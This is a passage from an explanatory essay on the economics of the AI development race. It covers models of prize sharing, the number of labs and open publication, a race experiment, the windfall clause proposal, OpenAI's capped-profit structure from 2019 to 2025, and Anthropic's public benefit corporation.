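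Sharing the prize slows the race in both models, even though fear of a catastrophe restrains racers in only one of them. This shared result follows from the assumption in both models that the gap between what the winner and loser receive is a main cause of haste. It is therefore little evidence of how much that gap influences the decisions of real companies.

### How many laboratories compete

The number of competitors also changes the reward for speed. In Gan's model, each added laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of its own hazard that each laboratory takes into account. With two laboratories, the hurdle is 5 percent a month, the period lasts about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6 percent. The laboratories then put all the compute they can into research, finish in under 15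 months and face an 81 percent probability of catastrophe.

Going from three laboratories to two therefore gives about as much extra time as pooling half the prize. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that, at a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may devote less compute to research as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one laboratory to five.

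Gan's comparison is a poor guide to mergers because each laboratory in it adds its own chips to the total. Going from three laboratories to two removes the third's chips, whereas a real merger would transfer them to a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each must split its resources between speed and safety. When more firms divide the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Mergers would therefore slow development in this model, even though the chips remain in use.

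In the same model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, one that achieves AGI can expect to benefit. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

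The effect of money on risk also changes at that critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they can spend on both speed and safety. A tax that took resources from a concentrated industry would therefore delay AGI and might make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of the strict antitrust enforcement and heavier taxes that Schneier and Sanders want.

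### Publishing the findings

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All laboratories then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears.

The hazard externality disappears as well. Each laboratory's research now moves everyone's arrival date by a small amount and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs the benefit of speed against all of the harm that comes with it. The stopping point is V = r, as under the common rule. In Gan's model, sharing money can't remove this externality. Even when the laboratories pool the entire prize, each still counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and they finish in 55 months instead of 69.

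The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler argument. A company that had to publish its results would pay the whole cost of the compute but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to use that compute for capability research. The project proposes a publication requirement for safety research only. American companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to around 25 percent, and publish the code and results with limited exceptions. Because of the publication requirement, an inspector would not need to judge whether an experiment was really about safety. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less useful.

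Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal.

- Delay. If a laboratory publishes six months late, it has a six-month head start, and part of the contest returns.
- Secrecy. Research that a laboratory keeps to itself gives it a private reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals. Published findings reach laboratories in other countries, which Gan's model leaves out.

The last of these could easily outweigh the benefit. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and thinks much of China's progress already comes from copying American models and methods. It therefore recommends publishing all AI research, but only as part of an international agreement. If American laboratories alone published their research, they might slow themselves down and speed up the laboratories they most fear.

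Late or partial publication carries a risk even without foreign rivals, because laboratories that were still racing could build on each other's older findings instead of repeating experiments. Gan's model can't capture this effect, because it uses the laboratories' average research as the input to the shared frontier and gives no bonus for combining different discoveries.

### How much the results depend on the inputs

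Gan takes the 18 months that competing laboratories would need, the 75 percent probability and the number of companies from an example in the AI Futures Project's proposals, which describe both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain. Gan then assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research and chooses the κ that makes this their best choice. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 points of the 8.3 percent hurdle. The contest has to account for the rest, so the prize's large role is partly a result of how Gan set up the calculation.

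If laboratories hurry for reasons other than the prize, redistribution would slow them less than the table suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes one such reason. A laboratory that believes its rivals are more careless than itself has a motive to finish first for everyone's sake, and the motive grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. Under the paper's formula, splitting the money equally would leave this motive in place. If laboratory leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary, as the developer told Lovely, a levy might hardly affect them.

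Gan's model also leaves out investors. Compute doubles every six months no matter what anyone expects to earn, and the laboratories' payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. The finding that a proportional levy leaves speed unchanged therefore applies only to how laboratories divide the compute they have. If the levy discouraged investors from paying for new data centres, laboratories would have less compute to divide and development would slow, but the model doesn't include this effect.

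Gan gives two answers for how much of the extra risk comes from the contest, depending on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead first had to count all the hazard from its own research, as very strict liability might require, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm from its speed gives three times as much weight to every private benefit, including the prize. The two answers average 65 percent.

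This average falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7 percent a month, and the contest accounts for a little over half of it. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make laboratories race, spending more than half their compute on research even if the prize is completely pooled. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the probability used in the model should be higher, but many people who think the danger is real would still put it in the range where redistribution has the least effect.

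The value of delay also depends on safety research. If researchers learned nothing during the period, V would be negative at every speed, and even under the common rule, laboratories would not slow down. An arrangement that delayed AI by narrowing the gap between winner and loser would then raise the risk. With learning at three quarters of the baseline rate, a slower path reduces the risk, but racing laboratories still go as fast as they can, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 89 percent.

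The laboratories in this model choose a speed once and keep it, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which can respond to each other as they go. Real companies watch their rivals closely, as Google did when it rushed out Bard.

### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival's haste. They paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

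The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each collect 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe in the 90 percent version could expect about 7 each.

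The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. A player's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict how that player raced.

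They then looked for other patterns they had not specified in advance, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis that allowed more for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

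The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant and depended on whether the analysis controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

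A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who suffered it, whereas a setback at an AI company can also harm others. Many players still took risks that were bad for themselves, which gives some support to the view that people copy a rival's haste even when doing so is plainly dangerous. The result is not direct evidence about redistribution, because every pair competed for the same 100 units and the loser received none of the prize. A version that gave the loser 25 or 40 of those units would test whether a narrower gap makes people more patient.

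## The windfall clause: a pledge to give away extreme profits

An AI company could shrink the prize for winning by promising in advance to give part of it away. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which a company would legally commit, while enormous profits were still a remote prospect, to donate a share of them if they ever came.

The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed the clause mainly for reasons of fairness. If AI put many people out of work while a few shareholders collected the gains, the donations would help those who lost out. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss slower innovation only as a possible side effect. But the pledge is a progressive levy, so it narrows the gap between winner and loser, and in Gan's model a narrower gap slows the laboratories.

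### Who pays, when and to whom

Any organisation that might earn such profits could sign, though O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies. Signing would be voluntary, but once made, the promise would be legally binding and would cover the company's subsidiaries. The amount due each year would depend on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with brackets that work like income tax brackets.

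| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits within the bracket | Donation at the top of the bracket, as a share of world output | The same donation, as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 1.809% | 18.09% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

The serious obligations start when a company's profits reach 1 percent of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket.

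Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company's profits reach a tenth of it, $10 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $1.8 trillion on the remaining $9 trillion. The total, $1.809 trillion, is about 1.8 percent of world output and about 18 percent of the company's profits.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, puts the donation in this case at about 1.81 percent of profits. That figure is a tenth of the correct one, because Huang and Manning mistook a share of world output for a share of profits. Their complaint that the pledge would leave the company extraordinarily rich still holds, since the company would keep almost $8.2 trillion a year.

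The money would go to a "distributor", the other party to the contract, which would spend it or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle who that should be, but they want a body that spends effectively, answers for its decisions and has the public's trust, and they think it should probably work worldwide. The distributor could pay everyone a basic income, but they would not spend all the money that way, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash.

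A company might sign to please its staff and customers, or to make governments less likely to seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

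The pledge also looked cheap. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion a year from then on. With a 1 percent chance of such success and a 10 percent annual discount rate, the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The legal argument also depends on this low expected cost, because American directors must act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost at signing, as they would a grant of stock options.

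### The race between safety and speed

Finding out whether such a pledge would make companies more careful requires a model of the tradeoff between safety and speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple one. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

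A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without inviting a challenge, so its safety is

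s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two teams with an enmity of 0.5, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. There is no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 19 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 23 percent if each knows both.

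### Adding the pledge

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to this model a pledge that the winner will donate a fraction τ of the prize. Companies may care about the causes that receive the money, so a donated dollar is worth 1 − d to them, compared with 1 for a dollar they keep. A donated dollar is therefore worth as much to them as a kept one when d is 0, and nothing when d is 1.

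The pledge changes the race as follows.

- The winner keeps 1 − τ and values its donations at τ(1 − d), so success is worth 1 − τd.
- A loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e). It values the donations at τ(1 − d), just as the winner does.
- The donations cancel out when one subtracts the loser's payoff from the winner's, so the gap between them is (1 − τ)e.
- Dividing this gap by the value of success gives the enmity that now governs the race, e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

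The leader's safety is Δ divided by this smaller enmity. Suppose the companies in the earlier example pledge half the prize and d is 0.2. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 28 percent. The leader also gains, because success is now worth only 0.9 to it but is so much more likely that its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65.

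Bova and colleagues therefore think companies would often want to sign. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that no company could benefit from its rivals' caution without making the pledge itself.

If companies sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only pledging the entire prize guarantees full safety. In the middling case that Bova and colleagues use (enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 2), two companies would accept such a pledge if d were no higher than about 0.4. The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because companies expect to gain less from racing without a pledge. With five companies, the limit is 0.67, so they might sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give their winnings away.

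Once the companies know their positions, a smaller pledge is enough to produce full safety. In the example with a lead of 0.2, that pledge is to give away about 65 percent of the prize, and the leader prefers it to any other. A leader so far ahead that it is already taking every precaution gains nothing by signing.

All of this depends on companies valuing the donations. If d is 1, the pledge cancels out of the formula, and even a very large one doesn't make anyone more careful. But in Gan's model, giving half the prize to outsiders adds seven months to the race even though the laboratories don't care about the recipients. The results differ because the losers in Gan's model have their own businesses, which a levy on the prize doesn't apply to. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present AI industry, where a company that comes second can still have a large business.

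### Who controls the donations

Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner and losers value the donations equally. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2023) argues that the two sides might value them very differently, because the winner's executives would probably choose the causes.

A chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company can claim 10 percent of its profits. If the company had to donate half its profits, the executive would have 5 percent to spend personally and might direct another 50 percent to favoured causes. Someone with strong political interests could easily prefer this. Rivals who disagreed with those politics would then have more reason to fear losing, and the clause would speed up the race.

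The objection can be expressed in Bova and colleagues' model. If the winner values the money it donates as much as the money it keeps, and the losers dislike its donations as much as its profits, the pledge leaves enmity unchanged. If the losers dislike the donations more than the profits, enmity rises.

Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues already intended the money to go to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set one up, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design. An independent recipient would largely answer the objection. However, O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest persuading companies to sign by letting them influence how the money is spent, and the objection would still partly apply to that arrangement.

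### What investors would do

If only one company signs the clause, its rivals can still offer investors a full share of any windfall, so capital may move to them. The race could then continue at the same pace, led by a less public-spirited company.

To address this problem, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could donate shares instead of cash, and could sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall. But someone still has to bear the cost. If it falls on the earlier shareholders, they have a reason not to sign. If the new shares are exempt, the pledge covers a smaller share of profits as the company raises money. Once half the shares are exempt, a 50 percent donation rate takes only 25 percent of the profits.

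Under Bova and colleagues' rule, nobody is bound until everyone has signed. This deals with the problem more directly, but one holdout, perhaps in another country, could block the whole scheme. Competition regulators might also object. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a review of the relevant law, says they are unlikely to declare an industry-wide clause void, but that the risk is serious enough to guard against.

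If every company did sign, investors might put less money into AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a company's present value. They add that a little less innovation may be acceptable when some of its harms fall on the public. Anyone who wants to delay AI would welcome lower investment, but it would have to fall far enough to cause a delay. The effect is probably larger now than it was in 2020, because investors who finance today's data centres may well be counting on very large profits, and a binding clause would take some of those profits away.

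### Keeping the promise after winning

Huang and Manning doubt that the clause would ever pay out. They point to the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4 percent of world output before the government broke it up. They expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise an AI company before its profits reach 1 percent of world output. If governments didn't, the company might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

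O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts readily enforce charitable promises. The contract could also give the distributor a stake in the company, or require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees. They admit that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive such a change in power.

Bova and colleagues find that companies that learn their positions during the race usually still prefer the original pledge to none, because their rivals' caution depends on it. But once a company has won, it no longer needs its rivals to be cautious, and each donation costs it money. If the rivals foresee this, the pledge may not make them any more cautious.

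Another approach, known as predistribution, is to spread ownership before the wealth arrives. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, suggest, for example, that AI companies could hand over shares in return for using publicly funded research. People who already own part of a company don't have to rely on its generosity, and they acquire their stake while they still have bargaining power.

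O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund that would buy such shares for the public. They agreed it would get companies used to sharing, but thought an immediate cost would be harder to accept than a remote one. Directors could also resist, since common takeover defences can block a buyer from acquiring as little as 10 to 15 percent of a company.

Early ownership is probably the more dependable way to share the gains, but it would not obviously slow AI development. A stake of the same size in every laboratory is a proportional levy, which does not affect speed in Gan's model. Huang and Manning also want wider access to compute and AI tools, which would speed up adoption and might speed up development.

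### Slower, or only safer?

In Bova and colleagues' model, taking more precautions slows a company down, so it finishes later. The model doesn't represent calendar time, however, so it can't be used to estimate the delay in months. If a laboratory could make its systems safer by hiring more people, without slowing its capability research, the clause might reduce the danger and leave the pace of development unchanged.

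The illustrative brackets would weaken either effect. In the earlier example, a pledge of half the prize cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. Under the brackets, a company whose profits equal 10 percent of world output would donate only 18 percent of them, which would lower the chance to 53 percent. If its profits equal 1 percent of world output, it would donate 0.9 percent of them, and the chance would stay close to 60 percent.

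Gan's model gives a similar result for pace. Suppose the winner's profits reach 10 percent of world output and two losers earn 2.5 percent each, the same ratio as in Gan's baseline. After their donations, the winner keeps about 8.2 percent and each loser keeps about 2.2 percent. The prize share falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, which would lengthen the 18-month race by roughly a month. If all three companies were a tenth as profitable, the clause would cause almost no delay.

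A company could even respond to the clause by spending more on research. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a badly designed clause might encourage unnecessary capital spending, because spending reduces the profits covered by the pledge. In the 20 percent bracket, an extra dollar of research costs shareholders only 80 cents, which makes the spending tempting to managers who care more about capability than profit.

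Higher rates would have more effect, but fewer companies would agree to them, especially now. A company with a 10 percent chance of earning those profits ten years from now would face an expected cost of about $170 billion, calculated the same way as the $649 million estimate. Its directors would find that cost much harder to justify to shareholders or a court.

This makes early signing important. A pledge that costs a company almost nothing when it signs will hardly affect its decisions that year, but will affect them more as the windfall becomes more likely. The delay would therefore come mostly near the end of the race, which is closer to the timing Bostrom favours than the delay from an annual tax would be.

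### Whether any laboratory has signed

No laboratory is known to have adopted a windfall clause. Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), a public forecasting question, closed in January 2025 with the answer no. Forecasters had put the chance at 1 percent. The laboratories knew of the idea, since three of the proposal's six authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind by July 2023, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*.

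Anthropic came somewhat closer while preparing to go public. It said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Together with earlier commitments, this would dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good, and more if its valuation reached certain milestones.

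The milestones resemble a windfall clause because the fraction they take rises with Anthropic's success. The rest is a fixed fraction, so by Gan's reasoning it gives Anthropic no reason to slow down. Anthropic would keep the fund within the company and had not yet explained who would choose the recipients. It ruled out lobbying and political giving, which answers part of Larks's objection.

OpenAI had earlier tried capping what each investor could earn instead of measuring the company's profits against the world economy.

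## OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, 2019 to 2025

From March 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. It released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 under that limit, so its history is the main real-world test of restricting private gain at a frontier laboratory. However, it is awkward evidence about slowing AI development, because OpenAI adopted the cap to speed up its work.

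### A limit that let money in

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, so nobody could invest in it for a return. By 2019 its leaders had noticed that the most impressive AI systems used the most compute, and they expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and grant stakes to employees. Vice, citing Wired, reported that the aim was to compete with corporate groups such as Google DeepMind. On the nonprofit's 2019 tax return, OpenAI described the new company as a way to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent" while keeping checks and balances.

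The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's statement of principles, the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their returns. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and that if it succeeded it would generate far more than it owed its investors. It did not present the cap as a way to slow down. In the announcement's only promise directly about pace, which was separate from the cap, OpenAI said it was willing to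 merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that left too little room for safety.

OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps because they were taking less risk. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* says that the company negotiated the cap with each investor, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that it was in "single digits now". In 2023 the press reported a new rule that would raise the caps by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so OpenAI had begun to loosen the cap well before removing it.

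### What one investment could return

TechCrunch illustrated the original cap with a $10 million investment, which would reach the limit only after returning $1 billion. How soon that might happen depends on the price the first investors paid. If they invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, $10 million would have bought a three-hundredth of the company, and they would have kept that fraction unless later share sales diluted it.

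| OpenAI's valuation | Value of the stake | Most the investor could keep under the cap | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $0.52 billion | $0.52 billion | none |
| $300 billion (March 2025) | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $1.67 billion | $1 billion | $0.67 billion |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $2.84 billion | $1 billion | $1.84 billion |
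| $1.25 trillion (reported target, autumn 2026) | $4.17 billion | $1 billion | $3.17 billion |

The last three valuations come from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Without a cap, the investor keeps the stake's full value. On these assumptions, the cap would have cost a first-round investor nothing until 2025. OpenAI did issue more shares, which would have pushed that date back. If dilution had halved the stake, the cap would have started to limit returns at a valuation of $600 billion, by which time OpenAI had removed it.

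A single-digit cap is much tighter. An investor whose return is capped at 100 times the investment needs to believe the chance of success is at least 1 in 100 to expect to break even. With a cap of eight times, that chance rises to 1 in 8, and an investor who bought in at a $20 billion valuation would reach the cap at $160 billion.

In Gan's model, how much a cap slows the race depends on its level, because it acts as a progressive tax whose rate jumps from zero to 100 percent at the cap. In the baseline, the winner ends up with four units and each loser with one, so letting every laboratory's owners keep at most four units would change nothing. A cap of 2.5 would lengthen the race from 18 months to 25. A cap of one would leave the winner no better off than the losers and lengthen the race to 55 months.

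OpenAI's cap differed from that calculation in two ways. No rival had a cap, and returns above OpenAI's went to the same nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap therefore didn't reduce the board's own reward for winning, and if the board cared about what the nonprofit could do with the money, it had as much reason to hurry as an ordinary owner. The cap also didn't make investors more patient, since an investor who expected to reach it couldn't gain from a bigger success but would still rather have the money sooner.

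### The money and its conditions

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, outside the first round and on different terms (Fortune, 2019). As a nonprofit, OpenAI had collected only about $130 million in donations. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more.

That November the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees held stakes in the company and expected to sell some of them soon. The dispute was not openly about speed, so it is little evidence of how a board would fare if it ordered a slowdown. But it showed that a legal right to overrule investors can be weak when the staff and the main supplier of compute can leave together.

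By then OpenAI needed far more capital, and investors began to attach conditions. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have had the nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares. OpenAI needed the goodwill of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because both supervise charities. They were concerned that the nonprofit might lose its assets and its authority over the mission. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still intended to drop the cap.

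Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who left the board in 2018, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk also ran a competitor, xAI, and in February 2025 led an offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, which the board rejected. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. The lawsuit put pressure on OpenAI to pay its nonprofit properly, but OpenAI removed the cap before the case came to trial in 2026.

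OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, removing the limit on what investors and employees could earn from their stakes. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

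The attorneys general obtained some conditions in return. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can order the company to halt a release. That power could affect the pace of AI development, or at least of releases, more directly than the cap did, if the committee is willing to use it.

### From a cap to a fixed share

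The exchange left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse off if it is enormously successful. Suppose capped investors and employees could have claimed $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap but would receive $312 billion with its 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would receive $2.6 trillion with its stake. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion.

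The restructuring therefore turned a steeply progressive levy into a proportional one, which has no effect on speed in Gan's model. One progressive element remains, because the foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That date is long after the AI Futures Project expects the takeoff period to begin.

### Whether the cap slowed OpenAI

There is no sign that the cap slowed OpenAI. The company was still under it when its technology set off Google's "code red", and when it released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Altman, who said in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, was not going to be paid more for finishing first, but OpenAI hurried anyway. The capped company was plainly faster than the nonprofit that came before it, because it could buy compute that donations would never have paid for. Nobody can observe how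 fast OpenAI would have gone if it had been an ordinary company from the start.

One explanation is that the cap was too high to matter. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post written soon after the announcement, Irpan (2020) likened a hundredfold return to what an investor might get from backing a very good company early. Hardly anyone turns down an investment because it can return only 100 times the money. This explanation fits the first round well, but it doesn't explain why investors in 2024 and 2025 insisted on a new structure. They can't have been bothered by a hundredfold limit, because a stake bought at a valuation of $157 billion would reach it only if OpenAI were worth $15.7 trillion.

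Investors may have objected to the lower caps that OpenAI negotiated later. That would mean the cap had started to bind and that OpenAI removed it for that reason. The timing fits, since investors attached conditions to their money just as OpenAI's valuation was climbing to levels at which a single-digit cap would cost them something. But they were also objecting to OpenAI's unusual structure as a whole. OpenAI explained in December 2024 that backers at this scale wanted conventional shares, which are also much easier to sell to the public later. It is unclear from the conditions how much of the complaint was about the cap itself.

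Competition for capital is probably the best explanation, because it accounts for both the cap's introduction and its removal. In 2019 OpenAI could not match Google's spending without investors, so it replaced a complete ban on private returns with a generous limit. By 2025 investors could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI instead, so the limit made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one AI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its choice as a necessity, so its account deserves some suspicion. But SoftBank did set conditions, and half of a $40 billion round depended on them.

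If this is right, a cap at a single laboratory can last only if it costs investors too little to slow development. If every laboratory had a cap, investors who disliked it would have to leave frontier AI altogether. Some presumably would, which would slow development by making compute harder to finance. Nobody has tried a cap of that kind, so OpenAI's experience is not evidence against one.

Removing the cap didn't produce an obvious surge either. OpenAI's valuation rose 70 percent, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. But the valuation of Anthropic, which had no cap, rose from about $350 billion in November 2025 to $965 billion around the end of May 2026. Investors were becoming more enthusiastic about frontier AI in general, so the rise in OpenAI's value can't be credited to its new structure.

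### Anthropic's different bargain

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose to restrict who runs the company rather than what its investors earn. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

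The duty to balance permits directors to hold back more than it requires them to. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors could defend a costly delay in court. Forcing a delay on them would be much harder, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, not members of the public who fear a catastrophe. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller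 and have never faced a choice on this scale.

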